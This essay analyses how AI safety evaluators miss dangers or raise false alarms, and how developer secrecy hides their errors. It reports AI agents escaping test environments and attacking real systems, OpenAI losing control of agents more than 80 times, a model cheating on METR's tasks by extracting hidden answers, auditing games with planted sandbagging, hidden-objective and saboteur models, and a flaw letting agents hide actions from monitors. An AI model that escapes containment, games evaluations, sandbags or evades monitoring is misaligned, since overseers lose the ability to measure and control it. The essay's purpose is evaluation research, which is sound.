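These evaluators all thought their tests were safer than they were. Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because the UK institute had no product to sell. A simpler explanation is that models had become more capable and persistent than the test designers expected. The institute discovered its problem much sooner than Anthropic did, perhaps because it knew the internet connection was open and was watching for trouble.

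Anthropic also misjudged what the break-ins meant. According to a critic quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

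Anthropic's first explanation was too reassuring, but not every break-in proves that a model will knowingly attack strangers. Irregular's models had been told to attack a target and falsely assured that they were offline.

### Warnings that held up

Later evidence gives more support to OpenAI's warning that Astra might have reached "Critical" for hacking. In December, the UK institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and the institute had not planted any weaknesses in it. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

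The institute disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more initial access to the network than it intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A criminal attacking a real company would probably have a harder time, so the result may overstate the danger. Even so, the institute says the result supports a "Critical" rating for both models. It is a government body that doesn't profit from sales of the model, so its support for OpenAI's warning makes a false alarm look unlikely.

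Anthropic gave a warning of its own earlier in the year. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In a reply to critics that Zvi reproduces, Amodei says he thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. The UK institute's tests suggest the worry about hacking was reasonable. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network.

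The clearest candidate for a false alarm is the White House's decision in June to delay GPT-5.6 over hacking concerns. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the UK institute's hardest network. But a model can do a lot of damage without passing the hardest test, and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its limits in the institute's July exercise. The delay may also have prevented some of the harm that would have justified it.

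### CAISI's change of mind

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

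CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws useless, but OpenAI's own account attributes that view to CAISI.

CAISI would have missed a danger if it had stopped at its first conclusion. The product was already on sale, so no deadline forced CAISI to stop, and its staff included specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI agents. An outside tester with four days and one kind of expertise might well have reported that the flaws were harmless.

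Government testers have also found serious weaknesses in developers' safeguards. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the testers found one way past them. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its protections against biological misuse. These findings don't show that the in-house teams' verdicts were wrong, because the testers were often examining prototypes that the companies were still improving. The UK institute also had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack.

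### The cases by evaluator

The table includes the 2025 biology warnings, which the trial with 153 novices tested. It leaves out the White House's decision on GPT-5.6 because that decision reportedly didn't come from a government institute. It also leaves out the Meta and Google break-ins because it isn't clear who was running those tests.

| Evaluator | Verdict | Later evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
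| **In-house teams** | | | |
| Anthropic | Risk from automated research is very low | METR's review; months of public use | Poorly supported, probably right |
| Anthropic | AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | METR's November estimate | Too reassuring, perhaps literally true |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Tests will not reach real systems | Break-ins during tests | Missed danger |
| Anthropic | Break-ins are not evidence of misaligned goals | Anthropic's later assessment | Too reassuring |
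| Anthropic | Mythos needs stronger safeguards before general release | UK institute's April result | Warning supported |
| OpenAI | Astra may have reached "Critical" for hacking | UK institute's December result | Warning supported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Models may help novices make biological weapons | Trial with 153 novices | Unresolved |
| **Outside testers** | | | |
| METR | Substantial acceleration is unlikely | METR's own investigation | Too reassuring |
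| METR | Sabotage risk is very low | No known catastrophe | No error found, but a weak check |
| Irregular | The test is isolated from the internet | Attack on a real website | Missed danger |
| **Government institutes** | | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models will stay within the simulated network | The institute's own monitoring | Missed danger |
| CAISI | Flaws in ChatGPT Agent are unexploitable | CAISI's further analysis | Missed danger, soon corrected |

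Seven of the twelve verdicts were too reassuring, and none was a proven false alarm. These counts can't be used to estimate how often evaluators miss dangers or raise false alarms, because the twelve cases are not a random sample and are very few compared with the 519 evaluations in developers' system cards alone. There are also only two or three verdicts from each kind of outside evaluator, far too few to compare one kind with another.

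The cases also overlap. METR's low expectations and Anthropic's August statement were both about the speed of research at Anthropic, so they may reflect one widely shared mistake. Irregular's test environment produced related incidents with other developers' models, so some of the break-ins at different companies could have the same cause. Both warnings that were later supported are based on tests by a single institute.

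The table also contains only errors that somebody discovered and made public. Suppose evaluators missed 20 dangers and raised 20 false alarms, and 30% of the missed dangers became public but only 5% of the false alarms did. The public would know of six missed dangers and one false alarm, although both were equally common. Some imbalance of this kind is likely, because break-ins are among the easiest missed dangers to discover and false alarms are hard to prove.

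Anthropic appears often for a similar reason. It publishes long risk reports and let METR examine its internal data, which gave outsiders more verdicts to check. A developer that published less and gave outsiders no access to its data could have made the same mistakes without appearing in the table.

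## Whose errors stay hidden

Some of an evaluator's errors stay hidden because nobody notices them. Others are known to a few people who can't tell anyone else or would rather not. How freely those people can speak depends heavily on who employs them and what agreements they have signed.

### Incidents that developers kept to themselves

OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned of this when Bonta sued the company in November 2026. NPR reported that the figure was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

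There were fewer separate missed dangers than these 80 or so cases suggest. The cases are OpenAI's own reports rather than confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out, and several could have resulted from one mistaken belief about how well a test environment would contain the agents. A developer that watches its agents closely will also record more incidents than one that doesn't, so a competitor with a shorter list may just have looked less carefully.

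OpenAI didn't always look hard enough either. By its own account, it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It has since admitted that it wasn't monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. CNA reported that several AI companies have disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", but two months later Bonta still had a higher count of incidents than the public did.

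Outsiders found some of these incidents because the agents had reached other people's computers. Outsiders are unlikely to notice an incident that stays within the developer's own network. For example, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

With a full list of the incidents OpenAI knows about, researchers could estimate how many it had missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose independent researchers found 10 incidents, 8 of which were already on OpenAI's list of 80. That would suggest that OpenAI notices about 80% of incidents, so there would be about 100 in total and it would have missed about 20. The true total would probably be higher, because incidents that leave obvious traces are easier for both OpenAI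 and the researchers to find.

### Models that never go on sale

A model that a developer uses only internally may never get a system card, so the public may never see a verdict on it or know it exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders know about them because Anthropic let METR investigate how it was using AI in its research.

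A developer's public verdict can also be more confident than its private one. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed more confidence than the private one that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling, and the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

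Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it hadn't told the public something it believed to be false. But readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the judgment was. That mattered because the speedup bears on whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold the company had set. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

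### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When only a developer's staff know about an error, the public may not learn of it unless one of them tells an outsider. OpenAI may have made that less likely when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

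Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes both accounts. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier.

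OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. It says they found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with an outside researcher who had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI suspected him of being the source of the leak. He denies it, and all three employees deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

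In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. OpenAI also told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

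The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate a leak, and working on safety doesn't make an employee who mishandles secrets immune from dismissal. But other employees have to decide what to tell outside testers without knowing what these three did wrong. Korbak and Balesni both say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Both are parties to the dispute, so this is weak evidence, but such fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate.

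Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic moved in this direction in October when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access". It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as the designs of its models. With a rule like that, employees don't have to guess how much they can say.

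### What outside testers may publish

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude with no right to share its findings outside the companies. Outside testers can usually publish more now, but developers still control much of what the public sees, and the terms vary even between projects by the same tester.

| Project | What the developer could do | What the tester could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
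| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI reviewed and approved the post | Its conclusions, with a warning about OpenAI's legal rights |
| METR's assessment of four companies | Redact or anonymise private information, or leave without explanation | Its conclusions, with a note of any redaction it considered highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's systems | Redact sensitive information | A broad summary, without being free to disclose the redactions |
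| METR's investigation of Anthropic | Redact any private information | Its main conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI | Request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Its conclusions, and how redactions affect them |

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol only to protect confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

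The test shows how much a reader can miss when a report leaves out details. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

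METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It based its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI abilities. If it had published only the 11-hour figure from its usual method, readers would have seen the most reassuring number without knowing that another reasonable way of counting gave a figure more than 20 times as large.

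METR was also reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. OpenAI learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, which makes that inference look too optimistic. But METR was discussing OpenAI's everyday internal use of its models, and the attack came from a test environment, which OpenAI may have monitored differently. Either way, a tester that relies on a developer's incident reports can't learn about incidents the developer missed or chose not to share.

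Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 suggest another way errors can stay hidden. A tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything it learns by testing an unreleased model is confidential. If the tester clears a model and OpenAI releases it, the tester can repeat its tests on the public version. But if the tester's warning persuades OpenAI to abandon the model, there is no public version to test, and the public may never hear of the warning or learn whether it was a false alarm. Under one of the contracts, most confidentiality ends after two years, but trade secrets stay protected.

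### Silent exits and missing evidence

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, but until they approved the release of their private information, any of them could withdraw without METR telling the public. A company with embarrassing results could therefore have withdrawn unnoticed, and readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth company did.

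METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement about details. It didn't object to redactions unless they seemed fairly important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful tester might leave out weak claims anyway, but the risk is that METR requires stronger evidence to criticise a company than to reassure the public about one. Its published findings would then be too favourable overall, even if each one were accurate.

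METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms when they each sent a researcher into OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the testers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The testers said they expected more transparency in future.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's November findings, but METR was free to say what kinds of evidence were missing. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

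Redactions like these protect METR, as well as Anthropic, from criticism. METR's researchers thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. If they chose the wrong interpretation, outsiders would struggle to show it, whether the error overstated or understated the acceleration. Infobae reported that METR acknowledges the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

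Testers also keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. The policy covers AI companies' technical secrets as well as METR's funding and its relationships with those companies, so some of the information an outsider would need to judge METR's independence may be confidential.

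Apollo Research has negotiated better terms for its work inside OpenAI. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But according to the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. If there is no other evidence and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which might make readers suspicious but wouldn't tell them what happened. OpenAI can reasonably object to Apollo publishing an employee's mistaken or malicious story, but the rule also gives the company control over the evidence most likely to reveal a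 failure by its own managers. After the dismissals, employees might also decide not to talk to Apollo.

Transluce, which is studying OpenAI's tests of how its models behave, can't share results about internal-only models with the public. If Transluce makes a mistake about one of those models, OpenAI may be the only other organisation able to notice.

### Why developers want secrecy

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. The second reason has merit, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating, a detailed explanation of how Anthropic sped up its own could help other developers do the same.

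Developers also worry that embedded evaluators could take their secrets to competitors. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential information. Developers that didn't trust evaluators to keep secrets would show them less, and the evaluators would miss more dangers.

Secrecy can be worth accepting because it can make a model safer, even while hiding more of the developer's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tester may publish everything but gets limited access and finds 30% of a developer's problems. Another tester agrees to confidentiality, finds 80% and may publish a third of what it finds. The public learns about a similar share of the problems in both cases (30% and 27%), but the developer has a chance to fix many more of them in the second.

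But a developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment could give the same reasons, and outsiders can't check whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers. A partial solution would be to show the full evidence to a second outside tester, under the same confidentiality terms, and let it publish whether it agreed. This might catch mistakes by the first tester without revealing anything to competitors. The two testers might share blind spots, however, especially if they had trained or worked together.

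### What governments publish

The UK AI Security Institute sometimes publishes detailed results and names the models, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It has also disclosed its own mistakes, including the 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of its tests. At other times it has kept models anonymous, as in May 2024, when it published results for five models identified only by colours. Outsiders could see roughly what leading models could do, but couldn't compare the institute's result for a particular model with anyone else's.

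The British and American institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI has since published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but left OpenAI to disclose the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Neither institute appears to publish a complete list of the models it has tested. Without one, outsiders can't tell what share of the institutes' verdicts has been published, or whether those are typical.

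Secrecy is easiest to justify when publishing the results could help an attacker. If an institute used classified intelligence to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a full report might reveal both what the model could do and what the government knew. This is also where outsiders are least likely to discover a danger that evaluators missed.

Freedom-of-information laws apply to both institutes because each is part of a government department. Anyone can request information from the British institute under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the act exempts information from or about the intelligence agencies and much of what companies provide in confidence. Officials can also withhold information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest favours release. In some cases, they can refuse to confirm or deny that they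 have the information, so a request may not establish whether a test took place.

The American law has similar exemptions for classified material and confidential business information. The Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), ruling that a business doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Much of what a developer gives CAISI for a voluntary test would probably meet that standard.

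Legislatures can find out more. Committees of the US Congress can demand documents from officials and companies and examine classified information in private. British parliamentary committees can also ask for papers and question officials, but ministers have more control over what those officials say. Committees need a reason to investigate, though, and while a disaster would give them one, a model held back unnecessarily might not unless its developer complained.

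### Do governments hide more than companies?

Governments may well hide more of their errors than companies do. Unlike companies, they can classify test results. An official who leaks state secrets may go to prison, while a company employee who leaks test results risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Government institutes are also hard to sue, so their mistakes are less likely to come out in court.

But an institute is rarely the only organisation that knows about its tests. When it tests an unreleased model with the developer's cooperation, the developer knows about the test and often learns the result. If an in-house team makes a mistake, nobody outside the company may ever find out. The public also has at least a limited legal right to ask the institutes for information, but no such general right against a private company. Governments can expose companies' secrets too, as Bonta did when he revealed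 how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

Both sides could be right, because in-house teams do far more testing and so could have more hidden errors in total even if government institutes hide a larger share of theirs. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose in-house teams reach 350 verdicts and government institutes reach 30, and that 10% of each are wrong. If 80% of the in-house errors and 95% of the government errors stay hidden, that is 28 hidden in-house errors and about 3 hidden government errors.

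The likely order also differs between the two kinds of error.

| Error | Most hidden | In between | Least hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | In-house teams | Government institutes | Outside testers |
| False alarm | Government institutes | In-house teams | Outside testers |

The dangers that in-house teams miss are probably the most likely to stay hidden, because the developer controls the models, the records and most of the people who know about them. The gap between OpenAI's private and public incident counts supports this, though it comes from one company, and other developers haven't had to give a state attorney general a similar count. Government institutes come next because they can keep a finding of no danger private. When outside testers publish their conclusions, their errors are easier to discover if a model later does harm. A paid contractor that reports only to its client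 belongs with the in-house teams, since the public may never learn that it found no danger.

A government's false alarm can be very hard to expose if it depends on classified evidence. The developer may suspect the warning is wrong, but it can't refute evidence it hasn't seen, and it may accept restrictions quietly to stay on good terms with officials. Warnings about downloadable models are easier to check. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat CAISI's published tests on DeepSeek's models, for example. Outside testers' false alarms are the easiest to discover because the developer can rebut them in public, though this doesn't help if it has abandoned the model.

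The public does not see an in-house team's false alarms, but the team's managers might. A manager who delays a launch because of a warning will want to know whether the delay was necessary, and can hold it against the team if it wasn't. In the threshold formula, v_F may therefore be fairly high for an in-house team even if no outsider hears of the error. Managers are less likely to punish a team for missing a danger that has not embarrassed the company.

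The evidence for the government institutes' position in both rows is thin. It consists of what the law allows them to withhold and a few published tests, and includes no known case of an institute concealing an error. An annual count of the models each institute tested, with the number of warnings and clean verdicts, would provide better evidence without naming a model or revealing how to misuse one.

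## Measuring evaluators on tests with a known answer

Researchers can find out which way an evaluator errs without waiting for harm. They train a dangerous trait into some models, mix in harmless ones and ask the evaluator which are which. Because the researchers know which models have the trait, they can count missed dangers (models with the trait that the evaluator clears) and false alarms (harmless models it warns about) equally well, which is rarely possible in real evaluations.

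### An example with 40 models

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models deliberately made dangerous and 20 harmless ones, and estimates the chance that each is dangerous. Suppose also that its estimates are accurate, so 9 of the 10 models it puts at 90% are dangerous.

| Estimated chance of danger | Planted models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 |

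The error rates depend on the threshold at which the evaluator starts to warn. The harm figures below count a missed danger as 90 units and a false alarm as 10, as in the threshold formula's example.

| Models it warns about | Missed-danger rate | False-alarm rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at 90% | 55% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Those at 60% or more | 25% | 25% | 500 |
| Those at 40% or more | 5% | 55% | 200 |

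An evaluator that warns only about the models at 90% misses 11 dangers and raises one false alarm. Its warning threshold is between 60% and 90%, far above the social threshold of 10%, so it leans towards too few warnings. If it warned at 60% or more, it would make five errors of each kind and look unbiased, but its threshold would still be above 40%, and so still well above the social threshold. Warning at 40% or more produces 11 false alarms and one missed danger, and does the least harm of the three policies.

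The organisers need the evaluator's probabilities as well as its verdicts, because verdicts alone don't show whether it missed dangers through weak testing or a high threshold for reporting them.

Forty models is also a small sample. An evaluator that misses 5 of 20 planted models could plausibly have a true missed-danger rate between about 9% and 49%.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known exercise of this kind tested only whether evaluators would miss a danger. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

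This result fits the complaint that outside testers miss dangers because developers show them too little, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The exercise included no harmless model, so it couldn't show whether the successful teams would also have judged a harmless one dangerous.

Unlike people, AI auditors can repeat such a test without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with tools for examining the model and its training data found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

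### The UK institute's exercise on sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute measured both kinds of error in an exercise on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. The organisers had given some of the three harmless models odd habits to arouse suspicion.

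In the first round, the team had 160 person-hours and couldn't retrain the models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, for a missed-danger rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. It was confident about releasing only one model, which was the sandbagging model it had missed.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Retraining can bring out abilities that a model is holding back. The team caught the sandbagging model it had missed before, but became less suspicious of the other one and cleared it. It also cleared one harmless model. The missed-danger rate stayed at 50%, and the false-alarm rate fell to 67%.

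The team ran out of time to retrain one of the harmless models and to retrain the remaining sandbagging model on the task where it was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that this retraining would probably have corrected both verdicts. A short deadline can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed dangers, if the evaluator is suspicious to begin with.

The evaluating team seems to have warned too readily, but Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models to estimate error rates. The team's main problem was telling the models apart. Its lowest estimate in either round was a 25% chance of sandbagging, so if it had issued warnings at a threshold of 10%, it would have warned about all five models both times. The scoring may also have distorted its estimates, because the team had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% to win outright. The researchers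 think it probably exaggerated its confidence.

### An easier test at Anthropic

An in-house evaluator did much better in a similar exercise. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave five models to a researcher who helps run Anthropic's real checks before release. Three of the models had learned to sabotage the company's work. Using an AI auditing agent, he classified all five correctly within two hours, so both error rates were zero. The agent's report and scores had pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, and he found the other two by reading individual conversations.

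This doesn't show that in-house teams are better evaluators than government institutes. Anthropic's saboteurs didn't try to hide what they were doing, whereas the sandbagging models were designed to be hard to catch. Anthropic also set the test that its own employee passed.

### The same auditors at two thresholds

A larger exercise shows how much the threshold matters. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to judge records of research projects rather than models. Some of the records contained deliberate sabotage. In each of 104 audits, the auditor estimated the probability of sabotage.

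If a probability of 54% or more counts as a warning, the auditors missed 49% of the sabotage and raised false alarms in 31% of the audits of honest research. At a cut-off of 30%, they missed 18% of the sabotage but raised false alarms in 73% of the audits of honest research. The same auditors could look lenient or alarmist depending on the cut-off. Given the invented harms used above, warning about every record would have been better than either cut-off, because the audits revealed so little.

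The auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Real sabotage is presumably much rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if sabotage affected 1% of projects, only about 1.6% of the audits that exceeded a 50% cut-off would have found a real case.

### When a rival does the testing

A second evaluator can sometimes expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer, especially if its incentives differ from the first one's. An in-house team gains from finding its company's model safe, while a competitor may gain from finding it dangerous. If both find it safe, commercial interest is less likely to explain the result.

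OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests.

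OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In one jailbreak test, however, Claude was level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Without that correction, OpenAI would have overstated a weakness in a competitor's product.

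Neither company seems to have exaggerated the dangers of its rival's models, but they had little reason to. The models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the results. The companies also showed each other their findings before publishing them on the same day, and a harsh report might have led the other company to respond in kind.

A rival that wants to find dangers in another company's models can still miss them because it doesn't know those models well. In Anthropic's test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which made OpenAI's look safer. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own set-up, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

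Using AI models as graders may also introduce bias. Claude scored many of the conversations in Anthropic's half of the exchange, though it usually couldn't see which model it was grading. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety on one measure when its own company's model was the judge, and close to last when other companies' models were. *SafePro* (2026) compared three AI graders and found no sign that they rated themselves as safer. Using graders from several companies would be an easy precaution.

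The exchange had no planted models, so it couldn't measure either company's error rates. Bowman and colleagues were unsure how many problems their tests had missed and how many of those they found would matter in real use.

### Repeating a test blind

In a blind repetition, another body runs the same test without knowing the first result. The back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors worked roughly this way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an "auditor of auditors" for AI could similarly have a separate auditor redo an audit with the same access. They also want the auditor of auditors to be able to revoke the accreditation of auditors that fall short.

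In the closest published example involving governments, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests in late 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The exercise wasn't blind and didn't test for danger, and the institutes' staff met weekly to compare notes. On school maths problems, Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, while Britain measured 94.8% and America 96.4%, according to *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes traced the gap to technical differences, such as how they extracted answers from the model's output, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

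On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American institute tested it and 73.3 when the British institute did. The American institute had spent more time improving the instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. In a danger test, a gap of that size could put the same model above the danger threshold for one institute and below it for another, even if neither had a reason to prefer either result.

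Secrecy makes tests harder to repeat, because developers don't want to hand over their models and testers don't want developers to see the questions. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that might help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) proposes using cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models.

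A second evaluator can also look for problems that the first one overlooked, as METR and Redwood Research did during their pilot inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the testers hadn't verified this. Such reviews mostly reveal missed dangers, because few people would ask a second evaluator to check a warning that the developer had already acted on.

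### Planted traits and artificial conditions

Evaluators may find planted traits easier to detect than natural ones, because the organisers have to choose a trait that they can describe and confirm. An evaluator could then score well and still miss dangers in real models. However, Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging models trained specifically to fool evaluators may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident.

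How researchers plant a trait also affects how often an evaluator finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models with planted traits. With the best tool, the auditor identified the trait in about 85% of attempts on models that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. Its success rate across all the models was 58%, which implies only about 31% on those that had learned from example conversations. The auditor could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success, so the benchmark didn't penalise false alarms.

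Evaluators tested on a standard set of planted models would probably learn to do well on those models in particular. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues show mathematically that developers have a similar incentive to specialise in whatever a fixed, published test measures. Choosing tasks at random from a hidden set reduces this incentive, but the benefit fades as the tasks leak. The organisers of evaluator tests would therefore have to keep making new planted models.

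Evaluators are also likely to be more careful when they know someone is checking their work, and the participants in all these exercises knew they were taking part in a test. A developer could make the test more realistic by slipping a planted model into the ordinary work of an outside tester or government institute. An in-house team would be harder to fool because its members may know how their company trained the model.

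An evaluator might behave differently in these exercises even if it tried no harder than usual, because a planted model has no launch date, customers or political sponsor. The exercises can therefore measure its skill and usual caution, but not how far commercial or political pressure would shift its verdict. To measure that, the organisers would have to make the evaluator believe that a real release depended on its answer.

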